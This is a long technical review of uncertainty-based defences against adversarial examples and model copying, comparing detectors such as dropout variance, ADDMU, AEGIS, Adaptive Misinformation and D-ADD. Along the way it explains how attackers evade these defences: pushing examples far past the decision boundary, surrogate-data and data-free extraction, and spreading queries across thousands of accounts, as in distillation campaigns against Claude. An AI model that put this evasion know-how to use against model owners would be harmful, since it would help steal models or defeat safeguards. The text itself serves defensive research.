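Fairness is a known concern with classifiers that decline to answer when unsure, because some groups of users send uncertain inputs more often than others. Suppose the trigger flags 28% of queries from one-tenth of customers and 8% of queries from everyone else. The overall rate is still 10%, but the smaller group gets refusals three and a half times as often. An owner who checks only the average won't notice the difference, so the false positive rate is worth measuring separately for each group the owner can identify.

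Pooling evidence by account can make this worse. It protects customers who occasionally trigger the detector, but a customer who sends ambiguous inputs every day builds up the same record as an attacker. In the earlier calculation, the rule flagged nearly all such accounts. A ban is much harsher than a noisy answer, so the owner should have a person look at the queries before banning an account. A review team could feasibly check some 550 flagged accounts, but not 100,000 flagged queries a day.

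Milder responses, such as altering the confidence score, also harm these honest users more than others, because they need the score most. Returning a confidence of 0.95 instead of 0.99 rarely matters, but returning 0.80 instead of 0.55 could persuade someone to accept a doubtful reading without checking it.

More training data wouldn't help these users. An epistemic trigger would shift the burden to users whose inputs are unfamiliar to the model. That could be just as unfair, but the owner could reduce the burden by adding such inputs to the next training set.

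## Epistemic uncertainty as a detector, alone and combined with aleatoric

An epistemic detector flags a query when several sampled networks disagree about it, so legitimate but ambiguous inputs, such as a half-filled ballot bubble, should pass. The detector catches attacks only if adversarial examples make the networks disagree. The main reason to expect disagreement is that adversarial examples may lie away from the training data.

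### The off-data hypothesis

Nearly every random arrangement of pixels looks like static, so natural images fill only a thin region, or manifold, of the space of possible images. Moving within this region changes what a picture shows, for example from a cat to a dog. An adversarial change alters the network's answer but not a person's, so Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, infer that it must push the image off the manifold. Sampled networks can disagree there because the training data do not force them to agree.

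How well this works depends on where the altered image lies relative to the training images and the decision boundary. Suppose an attacker changes a photograph of a cat until the network labels it "dog". If the result is far from all the training images of dogs, that distance reveals the attack. If it is close to them and also to the decision boundary, the distance is normal, but the sampled networks are likely to disagree about the label because small differences between them can change it. An image that is close to the training images of dogs and far from the boundary is the hardest to detect, because it passes both checks.

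### Detection by dropout variance

Feinman and colleagues used Monte Carlo dropout with 50 passes per image. If pₜ(c) is the probability of class c in pass t, p̄(c) is its average over the T passes and C is the number of classes, the score is

U(x) = (1/C) Σ꜀ [(1/T) Σₜ pₜ(c)² − p̄(c)²]

This score is the variance of the predictions across passes, so it measures only epistemic uncertainty. Smith and Gal later showed that it is proportional to the leading term in a series expansion of mutual information, which may explain why such a simple score works.

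The detector also estimates how densely the training images of the predicted class surround the query. If φ(x) is the output of the network's last hidden layer, the density is

K(x) = Σᵢ exp(−‖φ(x) − φ(xᵢ)‖² / σ²)

where the sum runs over those training images and σ sets how quickly their influence fades with distance. A logistic regression combines the two scores. Feinman and colleagues trained it on adversarial examples from the same attacks that they used in the test, which makes the test easier than facing an unknown attack.

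The attackers had full access to the network, so they could compute the gradient of its loss instead of estimating it through queries. The basic iterative method takes many small steps along this gradient. Feinman and colleagues ran one version that stopped as soon as the label changed and another that continued well past that point. They also tested the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single large step, and the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for a small change that fools the network.

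| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Images whose dropout variance rose | Images whose density fell | AUC of the combined detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign, one step | 74.7% | 70.1% | 0.72 |
| Basic iterative, stopped at the label change | 83.4% | 76.4% | 0.81 |
| Basic iterative, continued | 4.0% | 98.8% | 0.95 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 92.9% | 92.4% | 0.92 |

Continuing past the boundary almost eliminated the epistemic signal. Only 4% of the resulting images had higher variance than the originals, which fits the rule that mutual information can't exceed predictive entropy. The combined detector still reached an AUC of 0.95 because the density score compensated.

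The density results support the off-data hypothesis less than they seem to. The score compares an attacked cat image labelled "dog" with training images of dogs, so it could be low even if the image lay among the training cats. A low score therefore shows that the image is unusual for its assigned class, which is useful for detection, but not that it is unlike all the training data.

Across all attacks, the combined detector had an AUC of 0.86 on CIFAR-10, 0.90 on photographs of house numbers and 0.93 on MNIST. An attacker who knows about the dropout score can evade it, although this took more effort than evading other detectors of the time.

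### Ambiguous images and unnatural blends

To test whether mutual information is unaffected by ambiguity, Smith and Gal blended pairs of handwritten digits in two ways. The first averages the pixels, so a 1 and a 7 become two faint digits on top of each other, which nobody would write. The second uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into a short list of numbers and rebuilds the image from them. Averaging the lists for a 1 and a 7 and rebuilding an image from the result gives a single digit that could be either, as in careless handwriting.

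Entropy rose along both kinds of blend wherever the class was unclear. Mutual information peaked clearly along the pixel blends but stayed roughly constant along the autoencoder's blends, because the network had seen similar digits in training. Smith and Gal found the same difference at the midpoints of 3,000 random pairs of digits from different classes.

Decision-based attacks usually begin by blending two images pixel by pixel. The pixel-blend result suggests that low confidence on these early queries can reflect epistemic as well as aleatoric uncertainty. The low-confidence trigger of Zimmer and colleagues uses a single network, so it would respond to both without distinguishing them. An owner with several networks might be able to separate the attacker's blends from ambiguous inputs sent by honest users, since only the blends should have high mutual information.

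Whether this works would depend on the images. A pixel blend of a cat and a bird looks unlike anything a customer would photograph. But a blend of a blank ballot bubble and a filled one looks like a paler filled bubble, which voters often produce with pencils, so mutual information would probably stay low for the attacker's blends as well.

The experiment also covers only the start of an attack. After several rounds, a decision-based attacker's queries look like the original image with a small disturbance, so they are closer to the adversarial examples that Feinman and colleagues tested than to blends. The version of the basic iterative attack that stopped when the label changed is probably the closest match, and it raised dropout variance on 83% of CIFAR-10 images.

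### Attacked images that look more certain

Smith and Gal also attacked a classifier of cat and dog photographs. They took a network pretrained on ImageNet, replaced its final layer with a dropout layer and a new output layer, and ran 20 passes per photograph. The detector had to separate attacked photographs from ordinary ones, some of which had random noise added.

| Attack at strength 5 | AUC of entropy, 20 passes | AUC of mutual information, 20 passes |
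|---|---|---|
| Basic iterative | 0.071 | 0.728 |
| Momentum iterative | 0.048 | 0.657 |
| Fast gradient, one step | 0.426 | 0.557 |

An AUC of 0.071 means that a random attacked photograph had higher entropy than a random ordinary one only about 7% of the time, so the model's predictions were usually more certain for the attacked photographs. Smith and Gal suggest that many of the ordinary photographs were ambiguous to the model. The iterative attacks raised the probability of the wrong class, which reduced the entropy.

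Mutual information can be higher on an attacked image than on a clean one, even when the attacked image has lower entropy. Suppose four sampled networks all give an ambiguous clean image a 0.8 probability of being a cat. The entropy is 0.72 bits and the mutual information is zero. On an attacked image, three networks give "dog" a probability of 0.999 and the fourth gives it 0.85. The entropy is 0.23 bits, but the mutual information is 0.07 bits.

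An owner could reverse the entropy detector to flag images with unusually low predictive entropy. On this test, that would raise its AUC from 0.071 to 0.929, well above mutual information's 0.728. But the reversed detector would first flag the clearest ordinary photographs, and an attacker could avoid it by stopping closer to the boundary. It would also do little against the one-step attack, where its AUC would be 0.574.

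Mutual information also did badly against the one-step attack. Its AUC was 0.497, no better than chance, on the attacked images that changed the label. Smith and Gal suspect this result is connected to the attack's low success rate but didn't establish a connection.

Part of the weakness may come from dropout itself. In this test, all 20 passes shared the layers trained on ImageNet, so the sampled networks differed only in how they used the same features. Smith and Gal also mapped the uncertainty of a digit classifier by decoding images from every region of an autoencoder's latent space. They found "holes" where the images were nonsense but mutual information was low, and the classifier confidently labelled one shapeless image a "2".

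Smith and Gal attribute the holes to how dropout samples networks. The samples are all variations on one trained network, whereas networks trained from different random starting points may have learned quite different rules. A small ensemble of separately trained dropout networks reduced the holes on the map, but they did not measure how much this improved attack detection.

### Tests in which entropy did as well or better

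A speech-recognition test reversed the ranking of entropy and mutual information. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples for Speech Recognition via Uncertainty Quantification*, Däubener, Schönherr and colleagues (2020) attacked a recogniser of spoken digits by adding noise to make it transcribe a different sequence. They compared an ordinary network with three methods that sample several networks.

| Model | AUC of entropy | AUC of mutual information |
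|---|---|---|
| One ordinary network | 0.989 | not available |
| Dropout, 100 passes | 0.978 | 0.498 |
| Bayesian network, 5 samples | 0.988 | 0.794 |
| Ensemble of 5 networks | 0.990 | 0.993 |

Entropy worked for every model, while mutual information was useless with dropout and nearly perfect with an ensemble. When the noise was weaker, the ensemble's mutual information lost its advantage over entropy. Its AUC was 0.964, compared with 0.996 for entropy, so running several networks hardly improved detection for this recogniser.

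Entropy probably did so well here because the attack is harder than in image classification. It has to control the network's output at every moment of the recording, and the detector uses the highest entropy at any moment, so a single uncertain moment is enough to raise the score. On the models with several samples, the attack also failed to produce much of the target text.

*Closeness and Uncertainty Aware Adversarial Examples Detection in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Tuna, Catak and Eskil, 2021) compared the two kinds of uncertainty on images, using 50 dropout passes and a decomposition based on variance instead of entropy. Neither was consistently better. On CIFAR-10, at the lower of two attack strengths, the epistemic score had an AUC of 0.94 against the Carlini–Wagner attack and the aleatoric score had 0.87. Against the basic iterative attack, the epistemic score had 0.82 and the aleatoric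 score had 0.84.

Their most useful experiment tracked one image as the allowed change grew. Both kinds of uncertainty rose as the image approached the decision boundary, almost peaked where the label changed, and then fell as the network became confident in the wrong class. On MNIST, strengthening the basic iterative attack reduced the epistemic AUC from 0.93 to 0.60 and the aleatoric AUC from 0.95 to 0.64.

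On CIFAR-10, however, a stronger attack made detection easier, raising the aleatoric AUC from 0.84 to 0.94. The result may differ from the MNIST one because Tuna and colleagues passed the scores through a logistic regression trained on attacked images. The regression could have learned that *low* uncertainty indicated an attack, as it did in Smith and Gal's cats-and-dogs experiment. If so, a fixed rule that flags high uncertainty would not have benefited from the stronger attack.

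### Combining both signals on text

*ADDMU* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2022) detects adversarial text by measuring both kinds of uncertainty and combining them. The attacks it was tested on replace or misspell words until the classifier's label changes. TextFooler, for example, swaps words for near-synonyms. On SST-2, a collection of sentences from film reviews, it changed the label of 95% of the correctly classified sentences, using an average of 95 queries. Because of these repeated queries, the tests are closer to attacks on a prediction service than the image experiments were, although the detector scored only the finished texts and not the queries that led to them.

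The epistemic score, which Yin and colleagues call model uncertainty, is the variance over Nₘ dropout passes:

MU(x) = (1/C) Σ꜀ (1/Nₘ) Σⱼ (pⱼ(c) − p̄(c))²

Their "data uncertainty" is the masked-word version of averaging over perturbed copies. The detector makes N_d copies of the text with random words hidden. If y is the label of the original text and p_y(xᵢ) is the probability of that label for copy i, then

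DU(x) = (1/N_d) Σᵢ (1 − p_y(xᵢ))

This is only a loose measure of ambiguity, since a clear sentence can get a high score if its meaning depends on one word.

The two scores have different scales, so the detector converts each into a p-value, the share of clean texts with a score at least as high. Call these qₘ and q_d. Fisher's method multiplies them, and a small product indicates an attack. If the scores are independent on clean text, the combined p-value is

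q = k(1 − ln k), where k = qₘ · q_d

If both scores are in the top 10% for clean text, then k = 0.01 and q = 0.056, so the combination is stronger evidence than either score alone. A text in the top 2% on one score and the top 50% on the other has the same k and q.

The two scores are unlikely to be independent, since a text that is hard for the network tends to raise both. If they were identical, being in the top 10% on both would still be only 10% evidence, not the 5.6% that the formula gives. Yin and colleagues don't rely on the formula for their false positive rate, because they choose the threshold that flags 10% of natural texts. Dependence between the scores can therefore make the combination less useful, but it can't make the reported rate wrong.

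They then measured how many TextFooler examples each part detected at that threshold. AGNews is a collection of news items sorted by topic. In SNLI, the classifier must decide whether one sentence follows from another.

| Detection at 10% false positives | SST-2 | AGNews | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout variance (epistemic) | 51.9% | 82.0% | 65.1% |
| Masked copies (aleatoric) | 60.6% | 98.9% | 59.6% |
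| Both combined | 67.1% | 99.2% | 68.9% |

The better signal depended on the task. On AGNews, masked copies alone performed almost as well as the combination, with adding the epistemic score gaining only 0.3 percentage points. On SNLI, the epistemic score was better, perhaps because masking a word in such short sentences often destroys the information needed to compare them. Across all datasets, attacks and measures, the combination was best in 70 of 96 comparisons, and each signal alone was best in 12.

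A separate experiment suggests that the two scores carry different information. Yin and colleagues retrained the SST-2 classifier with adversarial examples added to its training data. Adding all 11,199 of them reduced TextFooler's success rate from 94% to 87%. Adding only the 2,799 with high epistemic and low aleatoric scores reduced it to 85%.

In some of the texts that the detector misses, the attack has changed the actual sentiment, so missing them is not really a failure. In one review, the BAE attack changed "a bright sheen" to "a bad sheen", which makes the review negative to a person too. Yin and colleagues asked people to relabel BAE's texts on SST-2, and these people judged that the sentiment had changed in 60% of the texts that the detector missed, compared with 14% of those it caught.

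### Adversarial examples far from the boundary

Most text attacks stop as soon as the label changes, which leaves their results near the decision boundary. A detector can therefore score well just by flagging low confidence. To remove this advantage, Yin and colleagues continued the attacks until the wrong label had a probability of at least 0.9, or 0.7 on SNLI. They call the results far-boundary examples.

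This has little downside for the attacker. On SST-2, TextFooler's average number of queries rose from 95 to 108, and its success rate stayed at about 95%. In one text about a football team, replacing "rock" with "trembles" gave the wrong label a probability of 57%, and also replacing "still" with "again" raised it to 95%. People's average rating of how well the SST-2 texts kept their original meaning fell only from 3.96 to 3.90 on a five-point scale.

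| TextFooler examples detected at 10% false positives | Stopped at the label change | Far from the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2, confidence | 64.0% | 31.2% |
| SST-2, ADDMU | 67.1% | 62.0% |
| AGNews, confidence | 95.2% | 82.0% |
| AGNews, ADDMU | 99.2% | 97.5% |
| SNLI, confidence | 56.7% | 26.8% |
| SNLI, ADDMU | 68.9% | 53.6% |

Confidence is the weakest signal against an attacker who sends a few more queries. On SST-2, its detection rate halved, although its AUC fell only from 0.88 to 0.82.

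Dropout variance alone still worked surprisingly well on far-boundary examples. On SST-2 it detected 54.4% of them, slightly more than the 51.9% near the boundary, and on AGNews detection rose from 82.0% to 90.7%. On SNLI it fell to 60.2%, still better than the combination's 53.6%, because masked copies did so badly on that dataset that including them made the detector worse.

This result may differ from the image results, where a confident attack nearly eliminated the epistemic signal, because the image attack made the model more confident. With two classes, an averaged prediction of 0.9 still allows up to 0.47 bits of mutual information, far more than most clean inputs have. At 0.999, the limit is 0.011 bits. An image attack can change every pixel slightly and push the probability very close to 1, whereas a text attack can replace only a limited number of words without changing the meaning.

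Image detectors have had mixed results with high-confidence adversarial examples. In *Selective and Features based Adversarial Example Detection*, Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and Déforges (2021) trained extra classifiers on a network's last layers, with an output trained to decide when to reject an input. With a threshold that rejected 10% of clean images, the detector caught all the high-confidence attacks on MNIST but only 56% on CIFAR-10.

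### Detectors from 2025 and 2026

These earlier detectors kept aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty separate until the last step. Several recent detectors instead measure how a prediction changes when the input is altered slightly, and use the result in an overall score. Some call this measurement epistemic uncertainty.

*Deep learning models are vulnerable, but adversarial examples are even more vulnerable* (2025) describes the detector most similar to ADDMU in its use of masking. It hides parts of an image, measures the resulting entropy, and flags the image if the entropy exceeds a threshold. Adversarial examples had consistently higher entropy than clean images. The score is aleatoric under the usual split because it doesn't involve disagreement between networks.

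Boughdiri, Msahli and Bifet (2026), in *AEGIS*, use three stages. A network trained on clean images and five kinds of attack first gives a rough classification of the input. The next stage makes ten altered copies, for example by flipping, blurring or compressing the image, and records five numbers:

- how often the label differs from the original one
- how often it differs from the most common label
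- how similar the network's early features remain
- how similar its middle features remain
- the average entropy of the predictions

An evidential network then turns these numbers into a decision and an uncertainty score. As in other evidential networks, it outputs an amount of evidence eₖ for each of K = 6 categories, which are "clean" and the five attacks. Its uncertainty score is

u = K/S, where S = Σₖ (eₖ + 1)

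With no evidence, S = 6 and u = 1. With 54 units of evidence, S = 60 and u = 0.1, whether all 54 units support "clean" or each category gets nine. The score therefore reflects the amount of evidence and does not measure conflict between categories. *Generalized Evidential Deep Learning* (2026) found that this kind of score follows the same trend as two Bayesian measures of how spread out the distribution over class probabilities is. That supports calling it epistemic, although part of the agreement follows from the definition of u, which falls as S grows.

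In AEGIS, however, u measures uncertainty about whether and how someone attacked the image, not about what the image shows. A high value means the five numbers form an unfamiliar pattern. The image classifier affects the score only through its responses to the ten copies.

On small ImageNet-style photographs, AEGIS had an AUC of 0.961 against the one-step gradient attack and 0.942 against an iterative one. It did worse against geometric changes such as rotation (0.883) and combinations of attacks left out of training (0.865). Replacing the evidential network with an ordinary softmax reduced the overall AUC from 0.921 to 0.858, a large effect for the last stage alone. The training procedure is hard to follow, because Boughdiri and colleagues write that they trained this stage only on clean images, which doesn't explain how it learned to recognise five attacks. They also did not measure the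 speed of AEGIS, although an owner would have to process eleven images for every query.

Evidential networks can be overconfident on adversarial inputs when used without such additions. Barker, Bethell and Gerasimou (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Quantification via Conflict-Aware Evidential Deep Learning*, address this without retraining the network. Their method makes several altered views of the input, measures how much the resulting predictions conflict, and reduces the total evidence when the conflict is high, which raises the reported uncertainty. They report that it reduced the share of adversarial inputs that the model accepted by up to about 90%, and the share of out-of-distribution inputs by up to about 55%. These are the best cases, so the typical improvement is smaller. An earlier version, *Quantifying Adversarial Uncertainty in Evidential Deep Learning using Conflict Resolution*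 (2025), notes that a previous attempt to stabilise evidential networks against small changes had left them significantly overconfident under attack.

Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *USAD*, test a batch of queries together instead of scoring each one. They still rely on the off-data hypothesis, but look for its effects on the spread of a batch's features. Their "global uncertainty" is

V = E[ℓ(f(x), f(x))] − E[ℓ(f(x), f(x′))]

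Here f(x) is the network's internal features for a query, x′ is another query, and ℓ is a similarity that equals 1 for identical features and approaches 0 for very different ones. V is therefore close to 0 for a batch of near-identical queries and close to 1 for a very varied one. The detector compares V with its value for a reference set of clean images. It also adds random noise to each query and compares how the features respond, which Zhou and colleagues call "local uncertainty". Neither V nor local uncertainty measures disagreement between sampled networks, so neither is epistemic uncertainty in the sense of the entropy decomposition.

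To set the threshold, the detector repeatedly mixes the queries with the reference images, splits them at random and recalculates the difference. It raises an alarm if the real difference is larger than, say, 95% of the shuffled ones. With batches of only ten queries, it detected nearly every attack that changed pixels by up to 4 steps on the 255-step scale. Zhou and colleagues also tested batches in which only 20% of the images were adversarial.

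Batch testing is well suited to detecting query-based attacks, which have to send many queries. The near-identical queries of a boundary search should also have an unusually small V, even if each one looks harmless. But ten frames from a security camera would too, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that harmless changes in traffic can trigger the test. The guaranteed false alarm rate applies only if legitimate queries resemble the reference set. Even then, at a 5% rate, a service with a million queries a day would test 100,000 batches of ten and raise about 5,000 false alarms.

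### The two signals compared

No single measure performed best in all these tests. Confidence and entropy take little compute and work near the decision boundary, where decision-based attackers make most of their queries. Disagreement between networks can reveal some confident adversarial examples that entropy misses, but it depends heavily on how the owner samples the networks. Combining the signals usually helped on text but took considerable compute. ADDMU uses 100 masked copies for most tasks, and its dropout score averages over ten more copies with ten passes each, for a total of about 200 passes per text.

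| | Aleatoric signal | Epistemic signal |
|---|---|---|
| Typical measures | Confidence or entropy of one network; predictions on masked copies | Mutual information; variance across dropout passes or an ensemble |
| What raises it | Ambiguous inputs; closeness to the decision boundary; sensitivity to small changes | Inputs on which the training data leave the sampled networks free to disagree |
| Attack stage it suits | Boundary searches and examples that stop just after the label changes | Unnatural pixel blends early in a search; finished examples, if the attack hasn't made all the networks confident |
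| Cost per query | 1 pass for confidence; 25 to 100 for ADDMU's masked copies | 20 to 100 dropout passes in most of these tests, or 5 separately trained networks |
| Typical false alarms | Half-filled ballot bubbles, blurred photographs, sentences that depend on one word | Coffee stains, new types of camera, unfamiliar subjects or writing styles |

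## Uncertainty in defences against model copying and membership inference

The detectors described so far look for inputs that the model gets wrong. An attacker who wants to copy the model doesn't need wrong answers, since every correct answer is a useful training example. The owner may still recognise the attack by its inputs, because few attackers have data like the owner's.

### Training a copy from answers

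The attacker sends inputs x₁, …, x_N, records the answers y₁, …, y_N and trains a network f′ to give the same answers. A common training loss is

−(1/N) Σᵢ Σ꜀ yᵢ(c) log f′(c | xᵢ)

where yᵢ(c) is the probability that the owner's model gave to class c. If the interface returns only labels, yᵢ(c) is 1 for the returned label and 0 for every other class.

The copy has to work on the owner's task, so the best queries would be inputs from that task, but attackers seldom have enough of them. Kariyappa and Qureshi (2020), in *Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation*, describe two substitutes. In the KnockoffNets attack, the attacker sends a surrogate dataset collected for another purpose, such as photographs of cats to copy a classifier of dog breeds. In Jacobian-based dataset augmentation, the attacker trains a rough copy on a few genuine images and uses it to turn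 each image x into a new query:

x′ = x + λ · sign(∇ₓ L(f′(x), y))

Each pixel moves by λ in the direction that raises the copy's loss L. The owner's model labels the new images, the attacker retrains the copy on the enlarged set, and the process repeats. Six rounds of doubling turn 150 images into 9,600.

Newer "data-free" attacks train a generator network to produce the queries, so they need no images. However, they need many more queries, about 20 million according to Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) in *D-ADD*.

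A network can learn about dogs from pictures of cats because the returned probabilities show how the owner's model responds to ears, fur and colours, whatever animal they belong to. When Mei and colleagues used 60,000 pictures of clothing to copy a classifier of handwritten digits, the copy classified 97.2% of digits correctly, compared with 99.3% for the original. A clothing classifier copied with pictures of digits did less well, reaching 48.7%, compared with 90.5% for the original.

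Pictures of clothing are out-of-distribution inputs for a digit classifier, so its epistemic uncertainty about them should be high. Most defences against copying therefore try to detect unfamiliar inputs, although several use a measure of something other than epistemic uncertainty.

### False answers to unfamiliar queries

Adaptive Misinformation, the defence that Kariyappa and Qureshi propose, gives true answers to familiar queries and false ones to the rest. It treats a query as unfamiliar when the model's confidence is below a threshold τ. Ordinary networks are often confident about strange inputs, so the owner trains the model with outlier exposure, which adds a second term to the loss:

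E[L(f(x), y)] + λ E[L(f(x′), U)]

The first average runs over the training data and the second over a collection of outliers x′. U gives every class the same probability, so the network learns to make uncertain predictions on the outliers.

The false answers come from a separate "misinformation" network f̂. Its training loss for an image with true class y is −log(1 − f̂(x, y)), which is lowest when f̂ gives the true class no probability. The owner returns a blend of the two networks:

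y′ = (1 − α) f(x) + α f̂(x), where α = 1/(1 + exp(ν(confidence − τ)))

Kariyappa and Qureshi set ν to 1,000, so the blend changes almost completely from the false answer to the true one as confidence crosses τ. With τ = 0.8, a query with a confidence of 0.81 gets the true answer and one with 0.79 gets the false answer, each with less than 0.01% of the other mixed in. The defence less than doubles the computation per query.

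In the main example, the attacker sent up to 50,000 surrogate images to copy a classifier of 17 kinds of flower. The copy reached an accuracy of 14.3%, where random guessing would give about 6%. Under Prediction Poisoning, an earlier defence that alters every answer, the copy reached 63.6% when the defended model had the same accuracy on clean inputs. Prediction Poisoning was less effective because its altered answers remained correlated with the true ones. On flowers and handwritten digits, copies stayed close to 50% accurate even when it altered the answers so much that the defended model's accuracy fell to zero.

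The 14.3% result came with a drop in the flower classifier's clean accuracy, from 98.2% without the defence to 91.1% with it. When Kariyappa and Qureshi limited the loss of clean accuracy to half a percentage point, the defence lowered the copy's accuracy by up to 40%.

The detector is described as detecting out-of-distribution inputs, but it measures the confidence of a single network, which the entropy decomposition counts as aleatoric uncertainty. Its score reflects unfamiliarity only because the network is trained with outlier exposure. Ambiguous inputs also lower confidence, so honest customers who submit them get deliberately wrong answers, which is worse than getting noisy ones.

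The choice of outliers probably helped too. For the digit and clothing classifiers, the outliers were handwritten Japanese characters and the attacker's queries were handwritten letters or digits, so the owner had trained on images similar to the attacker's. *SAME* (2023) reports that hostile and ordinary queries can overlap heavily even after outlier exposure.

### Networks trained to disagree

An ensemble of diverse models (EDM) uses disagreement between networks to protect the model. As *Isolation and Induction* (2023) describes it, the owner trains the networks to answer differently on out-of-distribution inputs, which makes the labels for those queries partly random. The networks should still agree on ordinary inputs.

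Training the members of an ensemble to disagree on unfamiliar inputs creates the epistemic signal deliberately, whereas the members of an ordinary ensemble may happen to agree. The owner also does not need to set a threshold, since the disagreement itself spoils the attacker's training data.

*SAME* criticises EDM for needing several networks and a collection of outliers to train them on. *Towards Data-Free Model Stealing in a Hard Label Setting* (2022) adds that attackers can defeat such defences by adapting how they generate queries.

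Wang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Training a Secure Model Against Data-Free Model Extraction*, seek a similar effect with a single network. Their method, AAUG (short for "attack-aware and uncertainty-guided"), randomly perturbs the network's weights for each prediction. Training makes the perturbations as large as possible on simulated out-of-distribution inputs and as small as possible on the training data, so answers should be stable for familiar queries and erratic for unfamiliar ones. The owner returns these answers directly, whereas Monte Carlo dropout involves measuring how much they vary. Wang and colleagues report that the method greatly reduces the accuracy of copies and is much more efficient than earlier defences.

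Mei and colleagues compared several defences against surrogate-data attacks that read the returned probabilities. Their own method, D-ADD, is in the last column.

| Accuracy of the copy | Undefended | Adaptive Misinformation | EDM | D-ADD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 97.2% | 83.5% | 51.3% | 10.2% |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 48.7% | 27.5% | 15.3% | 10.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 87.1% | 77.2% | 68.5% | 12.4% |
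| CIFAR-100 | 49.3% | 51.0% | 41.2% | 3.2% |
| Flowers-17 | 82.4% | 27.2% | 30.2% | 6.9% |

EDM beat Adaptive Misinformation on four of the five tasks, which suggests that trained disagreement works better than low confidence. Neither gave much protection on CIFAR-10, where the attacker used photographs from CIFAR-100 that look much like the owner's. On CIFAR-100, Adaptive Misinformation had no measurable benefit.

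### Adding the account's behaviour

Chakraborty, Ahamed and colleagues (2025), in *RADEP*, combine both kinds of uncertainty with a check on how an account behaves. Their uncertainty score is

U(x) = α₁(1 − confidence) + α₂H(x) + α₃(1 − M(x)) + α₄σ(x)

where H is the entropy of the prediction, M is the margin between the two most probable classes, and σ is an epistemic measure such as the variation across Monte Carlo dropout passes. The owner sets the weights on validation data. The first three terms overlap heavily. With two classes and a confidence of p, the margin is 2p − 1, so all three carry the same information. Only σ adds something that a single network can't provide.

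The behavioural check divides an account's queries into fixed intervals and looks for unusual query rates or unusually little variety. The owner then adds one of three levels of noise to the returned probabilities, depending on the uncertainty score, with a little noise added even for the least suspicious queries.

In twelve tests, covering three attacks on each of four image datasets, RADEP correctly classified 73% to 96% of queries as hostile or ordinary, 3 to 15 percentage points better than Adaptive Misinformation's detector. Against surrogate-data attacks on CIFAR-10, the full defence reduced the copy's accuracy from 69% to 47% when the interface returned labels alone, but only from 73% to 69% when it returned probabilities.

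These figures don't show whether the epistemic term justified its extra computation, because Chakraborty and colleagues did not test the parts separately. They also trained the owner's model on adversarial examples, which by itself lowered the accuracy of most copies. They report neither a false positive rate nor the clean accuracy of the defended model, so an owner can't tell how the defence would affect honest customers. The reported detection time of under 0.01 milliseconds is too short for several passes through a network, so the dropout passes are probably included in the 15 to 60 milliseconds reported for the response.

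### Honest queries that look stranger than hostile ones

All these defences assume that customers send inputs that resemble the training data. Mei and colleagues object that some honest queries are further from the training data than an attacker's. A customer's photographs may have a different resolution or background, while an attacker can download clean images similar to the training set.

They tested this by replacing the honest queries with images of the same classes from another source. For the digit classifier, they used USPS, a smaller and noisier collection of handwritten digits. For CIFAR-10, they used STL, which has photographs of nine of its ten classes. The table gives the share of attack queries that each detector missed when it wrongly flagged 5% of honest queries.

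| Honest queries | Attack queries | Missed by low confidence | Missed by D-ADD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Clothing | 5.3% | 0.0% |
| USPS | Clothing | 56.8% | 2.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 34.5% | 0.03% |
| STL | CIFAR-100 | 57.8% | 5.7% |

Low confidence went from detecting clothing very well to missing more than half of it, although neither the model nor the attack had changed. Even with ordinary customers, who sent clothing to the clothing classifier, it missed 91% of the attacker's digits. The network in these tests was not trained with outlier exposure.

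D-ADD judges an account's recent queries together. It stores the network's internal features for the last 16 or 32 queries and groups them by predicted class. For each class c, it compares the mean μ꜀ and covariance Σ꜀ of the account's features with the mean m꜀ and covariance S꜀ of the training images:

d꜀ = ‖μ꜀ − m꜀‖² + tr[Σ꜀ + S꜀ − 2(Σ꜀S꜀)^½]

The account's score is the average of these distances, weighted by the share of its queries in each class. If the score exceeds a threshold, the owner returns a random label. One odd photograph barely changes the score, but a window full of them raises it. Comparing class by class also avoids penalising a customer who photographs only three kinds of animal.

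Before making the comparison, the detector corrects for harmless differences such as resolution. If φ is a query's feature vector and p(c) its predicted probability for class c, the corrected vector is

φ′ = (1 − a)φ + a Σ꜀ p(c) m꜀

A confident prediction moves the query towards the centre of one class, so a grainy but recognisable digit looks typical, while an uncertain prediction moves it towards a point between several classes. The detector still measures unfamiliarity by distance, but a more confident prediction makes the query appear less unfamiliar. With this correction, the share of attack queries missed on CIFAR-100 fell from over 30% to below 5%.

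D-ADD reduced clean accuracy by less than half a percentage point on every task and added less than 5 milliseconds per query. Random labels also work against attackers who see only labels, and in a test on CIFAR-10 they reduced the copy's accuracy from 89% to 10%.

The main weakness is the reliance on accounts. A new account's window starts full of training images, so the first few hostile queries may get true answers. If each account could obtain eight true answers, a 50,000-query attack would need 6,250 accounts. Mei and colleagues consider the cost of thousands of accounts a deterrent, but the distillation campaigns against Claude used about 24,000. Those accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each, enough to fill a 32-query window about twenty times. A detector of this kind would have had enough queries to tell attackers from customers, provided their prompts differed.

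### Attackers with familiar data

Mei and colleagues also tested attackers who mix genuine images into their queries. With 5,000 CIFAR-10 images and a much larger number of surrogates, the copy reached 27.5% accuracy, compared with 89.4% without the defence. They count this as a success because the attacker would have done better with the 5,000 genuine images alone, which gave a copy with 70.5% accuracy. But an attacker who has genuine images can leave out the surrogates, and then none of the queries look unusual. On handwritten digits, 600 genuine images were enough to train a copy with 91.9% accuracy.

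In *MISLEADER*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue that such attackers are becoming more common, because large models learn from broad public data that attackers can also collect. Mei and colleagues hold that an attacker with enough familiar data could train a comparable model without copying anyone's, which is true if the data is labelled. Photographs are often free but expert labels are expensive, so an attacker with unlabelled images would still gain a lot from the answers of the owner's model.

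MISLEADER therefore gives up on detecting hostile queries and computes no uncertainty score. The owner replaces the original model f with a new model d, trained against a simulated copier f′:

min over d, max over f′ of E[L(f(x), d(x))] − λ E[L(f′(x̃), d(x̃))]

The first term keeps d close to the original on training images x. In the second term, x̃ is a cropped, flipped or recoloured training image that stands in for an attacker's query. The copier tries to match d on these images, and the owner trains d to make that difficult. The service averages three such models with different architectures.

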